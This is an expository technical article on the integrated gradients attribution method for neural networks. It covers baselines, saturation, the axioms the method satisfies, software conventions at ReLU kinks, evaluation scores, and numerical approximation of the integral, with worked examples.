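# Integrated gradients and the axiomatic approach to path attribution

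## Attribution, baselines and why the gradient at one point is not enough

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network or other differentiable model. It gives each input feature (a pixel of a photograph, a word in a question, an atom in a molecule) a number for its contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) presented the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, along with a set of axioms, which are properties that in their view any such method should have. They took part of the mathematics from the economics of cost sharing. They applied the method to a classifier of everyday photographs, a translation system, and a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes, from images of the retina. An eye specialist with a borderline case could use these numbers to check whether the grade came from the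 lesions or from something else in the image.

### The attribution problem

Here, a model is a function F that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one number. An image classifier has one output per class, so F is one of these outputs, usually the one for the class with the highest score. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. An attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a second input x', called the baseline. The value of aᵢ is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it.

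The list of attributions describes the model's behavior on one prediction, and the model may not match the world. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading such numbers as causal effects. If an attribution method attributes a patient's high risk score to a laboratory value, treating that value would not necessarily lower the patient's risk.

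Attribution is straightforward for a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, because each feature has its own term and the product wᵢxᵢ is its contribution. Practitioners routinely inspect these products. A deep network has no single coefficient per feature. The closest equivalent is the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives, and one backward pass through the network computes it. In a linear model ∂F/∂xᵢ equals wᵢ everywhere, so the gradient, or the gradient multiplied by the feature values, is an obvious first attempt at attribution for deep networks.

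### The baseline as a stand-in for absence

When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Sundararajan and colleagues use this to justify the need for a baseline. A network needs a number in every input slot, so the baseline supplies numbers that represent a feature's absence. For object recognition they use an all-black image, on which the network's score for any given object is close to zero. For text they replace the vectors that encode the words with all-zero vectors.

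Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, put the same idea at the centre of a rival method, DeepLIFT. They call the second input the "reference", and advise the user to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Zero is not always a good choice, because it does not always mean that a feature is absent. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar as a feature. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so 0 is a poor substitute for an unknown value. If a patient did have a reading of 0, a method that measures differences from 0 would also give blood sugar no credit for the model's prediction. The baseline therefore helps determine what an attribution measures, and choosing a good one is a problem in its own right.

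### A flat spot at the input

Most modern networks contain many rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so even in a network with a single ReLU, the gradient can fail to measure how much an input contributes to the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-variable network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. For x below 1, f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x. For x above 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and f(x) stays at 1. The output therefore rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so it attributes none of the rise to x. Multiplying the gradient by the feature value also gives 0.

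The slope that explains the rise lies further back, between 0 and 1. So one can walk from the baseline to the input in small steps, multiply the slope on each step by the length of the step, and add up the results. Four steps of length 0.5 suffice here:

| Step | Slope of f | Slope × step length | Output at end of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
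| 1.5 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third column adds up to 1, the full change in the output. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of f′(t) from 0 to 2 equals f(2) − f(0). The slope is undefined at the kink at 1, but a single point adds nothing to the integral. With a baseline of 1, the sum would correctly be 0, because the output does not change between 1 and 2. Integrated gradients extends this sum to n features by following the straight line from x' to x and adding up each feature's contribution separately.

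The gradient can understate a feature's importance even where the function is not perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey give the example of 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by about 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of about 0.034 at x = 1. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the output has levelled off around the input but depends heavily on the feature over a wider range.

Removing features one at a time, instead of using gradients, also fails on saturated models, as Shrikumar and colleagues show. For example, the output 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) is 1 when the inputs i₁ and i₂ are both 1, and both partial derivatives there are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough by itself. Both methods therefore give each input an attribution of 0, even though setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0. Integrating the partial derivatives as the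 two inputs rise together from 0 to 1 gives each input an attribution of 1/2.

### How common saturation is

A toy function proves only that the gradient can fail. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, an earlier paper by the same three authors (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), gives some evidence that it does fail on networks people use. They tested GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, on thirty random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They scaled the brightness of each photograph by a factor α from 0 (black) to 1 (the original) and recorded the score of the winning class. The score levelled off on all thirty, and on most of them by α = 0.2. The softmax, the classifier's last step, squeezes scores into probabilities and could have caused this, but the scores before the softmax and the activity of the intermediate layers flattened too. The authors suspected,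 but did not test, that gradients flatten only once the network has learned a feature well, which would make saturation a normal by-product of a good model.

Saturation was stronger in some networks than in others. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found it only in the last tenth of the way from α = 0 to α = 1. In a language model, they found it on nearly all of twenty test passages. After the words "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. The gradient for "more" was −0.0009, so the one word that makes "than" likely appeared to lower its probability slightly. Integrated gradients gave "more" an attribution of 0.66.

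One of their photographs shows a reflex camera, which GoogLeNet recognised with a score of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Either the network depended on that background, or the gradient was a poor measure of importance. The authors blackened those regions and ran the image again. The score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and the largest gradients still lay mostly outside the camera. They concluded that the second explanation was correct. This is probably right, but the test is weaker than it looks, because in the two-input example above, removing either input also leaves the output unchanged even though both inputs matter.

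### Why the authors turned to axioms

Integrated gradients also did better than the plain gradient in two larger tests in the 2016 paper. In the first, Sundararajan and colleagues ranked the pixels of 150 images by importance and blackened the top 5,000 in each, about a tenth of the image, a hundred at a time. The score dropped further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients. In the second, they took 100 images on which people had drawn boxes around the objects and measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the boxes. Integrated gradients put a larger share inside on 82 of the images, with an average difference of 8.4%.

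They trusted neither result very far. A photograph with thousands of black pixels scattered over it looks unlike the training data, so the score may drop because the image is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. Using a box around the object as the standard assumes that the network should rely only on the object. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf. This may be an error, or it may be correct because the network associates such butterflies with leaves. In the end they relied on inspecting many maps by eye, and admitted that this invites cherry-picking.

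By 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues had generalised the complaint. A disappointing test result can come from the perturbed data, a model that behaves badly, or a bad attribution method, and they found no empirical test that could tell these apart. In one of their examples, a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for had to classify "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish", and the attribution marked "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. They took this to be a correct explanation of a flaw the network had picked up in training, although it looks like an attribution error. Researchers cannot settle such cases by checking against a ground-truth attribution because, as Sarpong and Commey note, none exists.

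An axiom avoids the difficulty because it doesn't refer to any data set. For example, one axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A single counterexample is enough to show that a method fails this requirement, and the one-ReLU network is a counterexample for the gradient. Showing this doesn't require altering images or relying on human judgement. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims only that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method, not those of the data or the network. Even that claim is somewhat too strong, because axioms can exclude only the faults they describe.

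### The scores that experiments use

Most comparisons of attribution methods on images rely on a few standard scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced two of them in *RISE*, along with an attribution method based on random masks. The deletion score starts from the full image and removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first. After each step, the experimenter records the model's probability for the class and plots it against the fraction of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion score starts from an image emptied of content and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

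Deletion has a known weakness, which is that a removed pixel must be replaced with something else. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed with the fill-in value. (They also call this value a "baseline", but it is a setting of the test and separate from x'.) They proved that this instability exists even for linear models. If the fill-in value is zero, altering feature i changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that rank by weight times value, including integrated gradients, are optimal. If the test instead adds random noise to the feature, the size of the change depends only on wᵢ, and the plain gradient does best. For F(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at the point (10, 1), zeroing the features changes the output by 10 and 3 respectively, while noise that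 averages 0.5 changes it by 0.5 and 1.5, which reverses their order of importance.

Insertion gives steadier rankings, but the reason is not reassuring. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the model's training data. The score therefore favours maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data, which is not the same as identifying the pixels behind the model's prediction on the intact image.

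Localisation scores compare the attribution with a region that a person has marked, usually a box around the object. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists the common versions. The pointing game counts a hit when the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside the box. An energy-based variant measures the share of total attribution inside the box. Intersection over union divides the overlap between the highlighted region and the box by the total area they cover together.

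All of these measure how well a map agrees with a person, but the model may have used something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A map that correctly includes the road loses points. A method can also score well without using the model. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), a rule that always points at the centre of the image hits the object 69.6% of the time on PASCAL VOC, a widely used set of photographs, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Extremal perturbations, an attribution method in the same comparison, reached 88.0%. On the harder images the centre rule fell to 42.4%, so the score carries some information.

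*Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) suggests that the misses may be the most instructive cases, since they can expose a classifier that relies on the background. This matters in medical imaging. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) uses brain scans in which, according to earlier work, the tumour's type can be predicted from information outside the tumour alone. A model trained on those scans may depend on such cues, and a map that stays within the tumour would then score highly on localisation but fail to show those cues.

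## The integrated gradients formula and the axioms it satisfies

On the straight line from the baseline x' to the explained input x, every feature moves at a constant rate and all of them arrive together. The integrated gradients (IG) attribution of feature i is the distance that the feature moves, multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that feature along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

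Here α is the fraction of the distance covered from the baseline to the input being explained. The point x' + α(x − x') is the baseline when α = 0 and the input when α = 1. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points in between are darkened copies of the photograph, like those on which GoogLeNet's score levelled off. The integral is an average because α runs over an interval of length 1.

In a linear model the slope is wᵢ everywhere, so IG gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ), or wᵢxᵢ when the baseline is zero. The average matters when slopes change along the line, as they do for F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which grows from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 3/2. IG therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of 1 × 3/2 = 1.5, and these add up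 to the output, 3. Multiplying each feature by the gradient at (3, 1) would give 3 and 3, which add up to 6, twice the output.

### Completeness and sensitivity

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x'). To see why IG satisfies it, write g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) for the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x'). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG attributions. This is the gradient theorem for line integrals, which also holds for curved paths.

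Completeness puts attributions in the units of the model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the size of an attribution is the amount of the change in output that the feature accounts for, and its sign is the direction. This matters most when people use the score itself and not only the predicted class, as with a model that sets insurance premiums. Completeness also let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a network's activity score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the score at the baseline is close to zero, so they advise users to check that score.

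Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the output changes, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement on the one-ReLU network. IG satisfies it because the factor (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) gives zero attribution to every feature that stays the same, so by completeness the one feature that differs receives the whole change in output.

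Sundararajan and colleagues describe sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this holds for IG and other methods with monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, but not in general. For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Consider a path that Lundstrom and colleagues use in a related counterexample, which goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, because x₁ is 0, and on the second, because x₂ is 1. It increases only on the last leg, as x₂ falls back to 0. Integrating along this path therefore gives the attributions (0, 1). These satisfy completeness but not sensitivity, because x₂ gets all the credit even though only x₁ differs between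 the input and the baseline.

### Dummy, linearity and symmetry

Completeness is easy to satisfy. A rule that divides F(x) − F(x') equally among the n features satisfies it, along with sensitivity, implementation invariance, linearity and symmetry-preservation, but doesn't show which features mattered. Of the six axioms, the rule breaks only dummy, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. IG satisfies dummy because the partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere, so its average is also zero.

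The dummy axiom is a weak constraint on its own. It applies only to features that never affect the model's output, and pixels rarely meet that condition in a large trained network. A method could satisfy the axiom and still give a large attribution to a pixel with a tiny influence. The axiom becomes much stronger when combined with linearity.

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of models, aF + bG, to be the same weighted sum of the attributions for F and G. IG satisfies this axiom because differentiation and integration are both linear. For an ensemble that averages the outputs of several models, a user can therefore compute attributions for each model and average them. A user can also explain why a classifier scored "cat" above "dog" by subtracting the attributions for the "dog" score from those for the "cat" score. Attributions for the scores can't be combined this way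 to give attributions for the probabilities, because the softmax that produces the probabilities is not a weighted sum of the scores.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that any method satisfying both dummy and linearity can depend on the model only through ∂F/∂xᵢ when it computes feature i's attribution. If two differentiable models F and G have the same partial derivative with respect to xᵢ everywhere, then F − G does not depend on xᵢ. Its attribution to feature i is therefore zero by dummy, so by linearity F and G must give feature i the same attribution. The result rules out the equal split and largely explains why the formula contains a partial derivative.

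Symmetry-preservation requires two features to get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. On the straight line, two such features stay equal at every point, so their partial derivatives are equal there too. Lerma and Lucas (2021) illustrate how a curved path can fail in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. For F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the attribution of x₁ is the area under the path inside the unit square, and that of x₂ is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, but they are equal only if the path divides the square in half, as the diagonal does.

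In a model that adds up word vectors, the axiom guarantees that two occurrences of the same word get the same attribution. It guarantees little in an image classifier, where hardly any two pixels are interchangeable. Equal attributions can also reveal a flaw in a model's architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that a chemistry network gave several atoms of a molecule identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The network did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

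### Two networks that compute one function

Implementation invariance requires two networks to get identical attributions if their outputs are equal for all inputs, however differently they compute them. IG satisfies it because partial derivatives belong to the function and not to the code or weights that compute it. Many rival methods do not, and Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

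f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is at least 1, both ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) equal x₁ − 1, so the networks give the same output. When x₁ is below 1, the input to the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0.

Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The straight line between them consists of the points (3α, α), with α from 0 to 1. Up to α = 1/2, the outer ReLU outputs 0, so the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are both 0. For larger α, the output is 3α − 1 − α, and the slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The average slopes are therefore 1/2 and −1/2. IG multiplies each by the change in its input, which gives (3 × 1/2, 1 × −1/2) = (1.5, −0.5) for both networks.

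DeepLIFT's rescale rule, from Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the slope of each ReLU with the change in the unit's output from baseline to input, divided by the change in the value entering the unit. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios together on the way back to the features.

| Quantity | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at the inner ReLU for x₁ | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Ratio at the inner ReLU for x₂ | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
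| Ratio at the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| DeepLIFT attribution of x₁ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| DeepLIFT attribution of x₂ | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |
| IG attributions | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Both DeepLIFT answers are complete, so checking their sums would not reveal the disagreement. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute it to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. Their formula for this is slightly misleading because it describes a single chain of functions, where the intermediate changes cancel and the rule does hold. The rule fails when a unit combines several inputs that have all changed. If x₂ stays at 0 and only x₁ moves from 0 to 3, DeepLIFT gives x₁ an attribution of 2 in both networks. If x₂ moves as well, the ratio at the outer ReLU reflects both changes, and the result depends on whether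 the network applies its threshold of 1 before or after combining the two features. Derivatives avoid this because, at any single point, multiplying and summing the slopes through either network gives the same partial derivative.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes scores backwards layer by layer and gives different attributions for f and g. Newer versions of LRP still have this problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a rule designed for the multiplications inside Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For the function x₁x₂x₃, the rule's scores depend on which two factors the network multiplies first. With a baseline of zero, IG gives each factor a third of the product regardless of the order.

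Network f also shows that two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, violate sensitivity. With x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but both methods give x₂ an attribution of zero because they discard the negative signals that reach a ReLU during backpropagation.

### Paths that run along a kink

The proof of completeness differentiates F along the path, but a ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous, and differentiable except on a set of zero volume ("almost everywhere"). Lerma and Lucas show that this condition is too weak, for two reasons.

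Cantor's staircase, for example, is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Integrating the slope gives 0, not 1. Lerma and Lucas exclude such functions by requiring F to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed constant times the distance the input moves. Common networks satisfy this condition, so it is rarely a restriction in practice.

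The other reason, which matters more for real models, is that a function can be differentiable almost everywhere in the input space and still have no gradient at any point of the path, because a line has zero volume. Lerma and Lucas therefore also require F to be differentiable at almost every point of the path. Under these two conditions, the fundamental theorem of calculus applies to the output as a function of α.

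The function max(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), breaks the second condition. Every point on the line between them has x₁ = x₂. Raising x₁ slightly raises the maximum by the same amount, while lowering x₁ leaves the maximum unchanged, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ does not exist. The same is true for x₂, so IG is, strictly speaking, undefined here.

Software still returns attributions. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) note in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that the libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax all set the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0. If a programmer writes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the ReLU's input is 0 along the whole path, so its slope counts as 0. Only the "+ x₂" contributes, and the attributions are (0, 1). Writing the same function as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). PyTorch's built-in maximum gives (0.5, 0.5)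 because it splits the gradient equally at a tie, as a developer explains in the forum thread *Gradient of maximum and minimum functions*. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library applies its conventions for kinks to each elementary operation separately, so rewriting a formula can change the result.

Any other split is possible too. Bertoin and colleagues observe that ReLU(z) + s(ReLU(−z) − ReLU(z) + z) equals ReLU(z) for every z, because the bracket is always zero, but the software returns a slope of s at z = 0. Using this version in the first formula for the maximum gives the attributions (s, 1 − s). With s = 5, the attributions are (5, −4), even though the function is symmetric in its two inputs.

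Each of these answers adds up to 1, the correct total. Bolte and Pauwels (2019) prove in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* that the gradients software returns for standard networks, integrated along a straight line, give the exact change in output, whatever values the software uses at kinks. In the example, the output rises at a rate of 1 as both features increase together, and each returned pair of slopes adds up to 1. The direction of the path determines this sum but not how it is split between the features. Completeness therefore still holds in software, but implementation invariance and symmetry-preservation can fail, and the usual check on the sum cannot detect this.

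Replacing the ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, fixes this case. Softplus is smooth, approaches the ReLU as β grows, and has a slope of exactly 1/2 at zero, so both ways of writing the maximum give (0.5, 0.5) for every β. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove more generally that the IG attributions of the softplus network converge to those of the original as β grows, provided the path meets kinks only at isolated points or on other negligible sets.

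Most paths are of this harmless kind, but ties that last for the whole path are not unusual. They can occur in a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, wherever a photograph has a patch of uniform colour and the baseline is black. Rounding also produces exact zeros more often than the theory predicts. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and checked whether setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 0 or to 1 ever changed the gradient on a collection of handwritten digits. The gradient changed for 40% of the draws at 32-bit precision, the default in these libraries, for all of them at 16 bits, and for none at 64 bits. They measured gradients with respect to weights, not attributions, and a chance zero at one point on the path would alter only one of the many gradients that IG averages, so it is a less serious concern than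 a long-lasting tie.

### Should the implementation matter?

Attributions should satisfy implementation invariance because they should explain the prediction, which depends only on the function the network computes. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so different sets of weights can compute the same function, and which set training reaches may depend on where it started. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of how its output varies with its inputs.

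However, implementation invariance guarantees equal attributions only for networks that give equal outputs on all inputs. An engineer who merges two layers to speed up a network can therefore expect the same attributions, apart from ties and rounding. Retraining can change them, because even two networks that agree on every test image may differ on the darkened images between the baseline and the input, where IG takes its gradients. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of time-series classifiers, uses "implementation invariance" to mean the similarity of attributions across training runs. This similarity is useful to measure, but the axiom does not imply it.

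The invariance also assumes that everything except the model stays the same. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows paths derived from a causal graph of the features, makes this explicit by holding the graph and its mechanisms fixed while the model varies. Plain IG similarly requires both networks to use the same baseline.

A more basic objection is that the axiom discards information some users want. Network f subtracts x₂ before it applies the threshold to x₁, and network g applies the threshold first. An engineer trying to understand or repair a model may care about this difference, but IG gives both networks the same attributions. In their conclusion, Sundararajan and colleagues concede that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". The objection is correct, but it does little to support the methods that break the axiom. DeepLIFT's attributions, (1.5, −0.5)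 and (2, −1), show that the networks differ but not how, and a user with only one of the networks could not make the comparison.

Explaining the mechanism is a separate task with its own difficulties. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses and how it implements that algorithm. A complete record of a network's arithmetic always explains its output at the level of implementation, but it is usually too long to help anyone understand the network. Shorter explanations may not be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small networks trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of a network reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

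IG can be extended to look inside a network, at the price of invariance. Lundstrom and colleagues split the network at a hidden layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)), where H(x) lists the values of the layer's neurons. The part of feature i's attribution that passes through neuron j is

IGᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂G/∂Hⱼ)(∂Hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both derivatives taken along the straight line. By the chain rule, adding these parts over all neurons in the layer gives IGᵢ again. The totals are the same for any two equivalent networks, but the breakdown depends on the neurons each one has.

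They tried this on a photograph of two traffic lights. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how much of the attribution inside a box around the right-hand light passed through each one. After they removed the top 1%, the attributions moved to the left-hand light, and the classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.9809 to 0.9958. When they instead removed the top 1% of neurons by overall contribution, the attributions scattered across the image and the confidence fell to 0.9391. On this image, at least, the breakdown identified neurons tied to one object, which pixel attributions alone could not do.

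## Computing the integral and measuring its error

For a trained network, the integral in the IG formula almost never has a usable closed form, so software replaces it with a sum. The user chooses the number of steps, m, and the program runs a short loop:

1. Place m points on the line from the baseline to the input, at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1.
2. At each point x' + α(x − x'), run the network forwards and backwards to get the gradient of F.
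3. Average the m gradients, feature by feature.
4. Multiply each feature's average by xᵢ − x'ᵢ.

Approximating the integral takes m forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of features. The points are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in one batch.

The loop computes a right-endpoint Riemann sum. It cuts the line into m equal steps and uses the slope at the end of each step for the whole step. With one step and a zero baseline, the result is the gradient multiplied by the input. For F = x₁x₂ at (3, 1), the exact attributions are (1.5, 1.5). One step gives (3, 3), four steps give (1.875, 1.875) and a hundred give (1.515, 1.515). The slopes grow along this line, so using the slope at the end of each step overestimates the attributions. Using the slope at the start of each step underestimates them by the same amount.

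### Where to take the gradients

The midpoint rule takes the gradient halfway through each step. The trapezoid rule averages the left-endpoint and right-endpoint sums, so it uses m + 1 points and gives the first and last half weight. Both are exact when the gradient changes at a constant rate, as it does for x₁x₂. For other smooth functions, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of an endpoint rule but quarters that of the midpoint and trapezoid rules.

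Gauss-Legendre quadrature does not require equal spacing. It chooses the positions and weights of its m points so that the sum is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. For example, F(x) = x⁴ has slope 4x³, so two points are enough to compute the correct attribution of 1 for baseline 0 and input 1.

| Rule | Values of α | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right endpoint | 0.5, 1 | 2.25 |
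| Trapezoid | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1.25 |
| Midpoint | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 0.211, 0.789 | 1 |

Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, and Alibi, another open-source library, default to Gauss-Legendre with 50 points. This method works best on smooth models. In a ReLU network, the gradient along the line is constant except where a ReLU switches on or off, which can make it jump. Polynomials fit these jumps badly, so Gauss-Legendre loses most of its advantage.

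### The completeness gap

Exact IG attributions sum to F(x) − F(x'). The sum of the computed attributions generally differs from this value, and the difference is the completeness gap. Measuring it takes only two extra evaluations of the model, at the input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the gap and to add steps if it is too large.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, prove what the gap measures. Let g(α) again be the output at each point of the line. By the chain rule, adding the computed attributions over all features gives

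(1/m) × [g′(1/m) + g′(2/m) + … + g′(1)].

This is the right-endpoint sum for the integral of g′ from 0 to 1, whose true value is F(x) − F(x'), so the size of the gap is exactly the numerical error in that integral. Feng and colleagues assume that F is continuously differentiable, which a ReLU network is not, but the argument requires only the chain rule at the sampled points and the completeness of exact IG. It therefore also covers lines that cross bends at isolated points. The same algebra works for the other rules, with their own points and weights.

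The result also shows that the check does not measure the error in each feature's attribution. If eᵢ is the error for feature i, the gap is only |e₁ + … + eₙ|, and n can exceed 100,000 for a photograph.

### Errors that cancel

Let F(x₁, x₂) = h(x₁) − h(x₂), where h(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is the earlier one-ReLU network. With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 2), the exact attributions are (1, −1). Five right-endpoint steps take gradients where both features equal 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope of h is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so its average is 2/5 and the computed attributions are (0.8, −0.8). Each is 20% too small in magnitude, but their sum is 0, which equals the true change in output, so the gap is 0.

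More steps would reduce the errors, but the gap does not show that they are needed. The two halves of F cancel everywhere on the line, so the gap is 0 for any number of steps. A single step passes the check, although it gives (0, 0).

Comparing attributions at two step counts is a better test, but it can fail too. Ten steps also give (0.8, −0.8), because one of the new points falls exactly on the ReLU's bend, where standard libraries set the slope to 0. Fifty steps give (0.96, −0.96).

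Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, give the same warning about cancelling errors, and found a related problem in a language model. They attributed an uncertainty score between 0 and 1 to the words of a prompt using expected gradients, a variant of IG that draws baselines and points on the line at random, which adds sampling error. On four synthetic questions, with other prompts as baselines, drawing more samples barely changed the ranking of the words (median correlation 0.995). But the attributions themselves differed by 16%, and the median gap was 0.065, well above the researchers' limit of 0.01. With an all-zero baseline, the gap was 0.64 even though the rankings still had a correlation of 0.984, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the attributions are accurate.

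The gap can also be tiny when the attributions explain the wrong comparison. In one of these questions, adding a test result to the prompt lowered the uncertainty score by 0.479. To use the shorter prompt as a baseline, Achara and colleagues had to fit it to the length and position settings of the longer one. From this altered baseline to the longer prompt, the score rose by 0.003. The IG attributions summed to within about 0.00001 of that rise, but they did not explain the original drop.

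### Exact attributions for piecewise-linear networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to measure the errors directly by computing IG exactly for networks built from ReLUs, max-pooling and linear layers. Their algorithm finds every point on the line from the baseline to the input where the network's function bends.

A linear layer maps a straight line to a straight line. A ReLU then bends it wherever the value entering the unit crosses zero. If that value is q at the start of the line and r at the end, the crossing is at α = q/(q − r), provided this lies between 0 and 1. The algorithm finds the crossings for every unit in the first layer and cuts the line there. Each piece is still straight when it reaches the next layer, so the algorithm repeats the procedure on each piece and maps the new cuts back to the original line. After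 the last layer, the gradient is constant on every piece. Summing these gradients, each weighted by the length of its piece, gives the exact integral.

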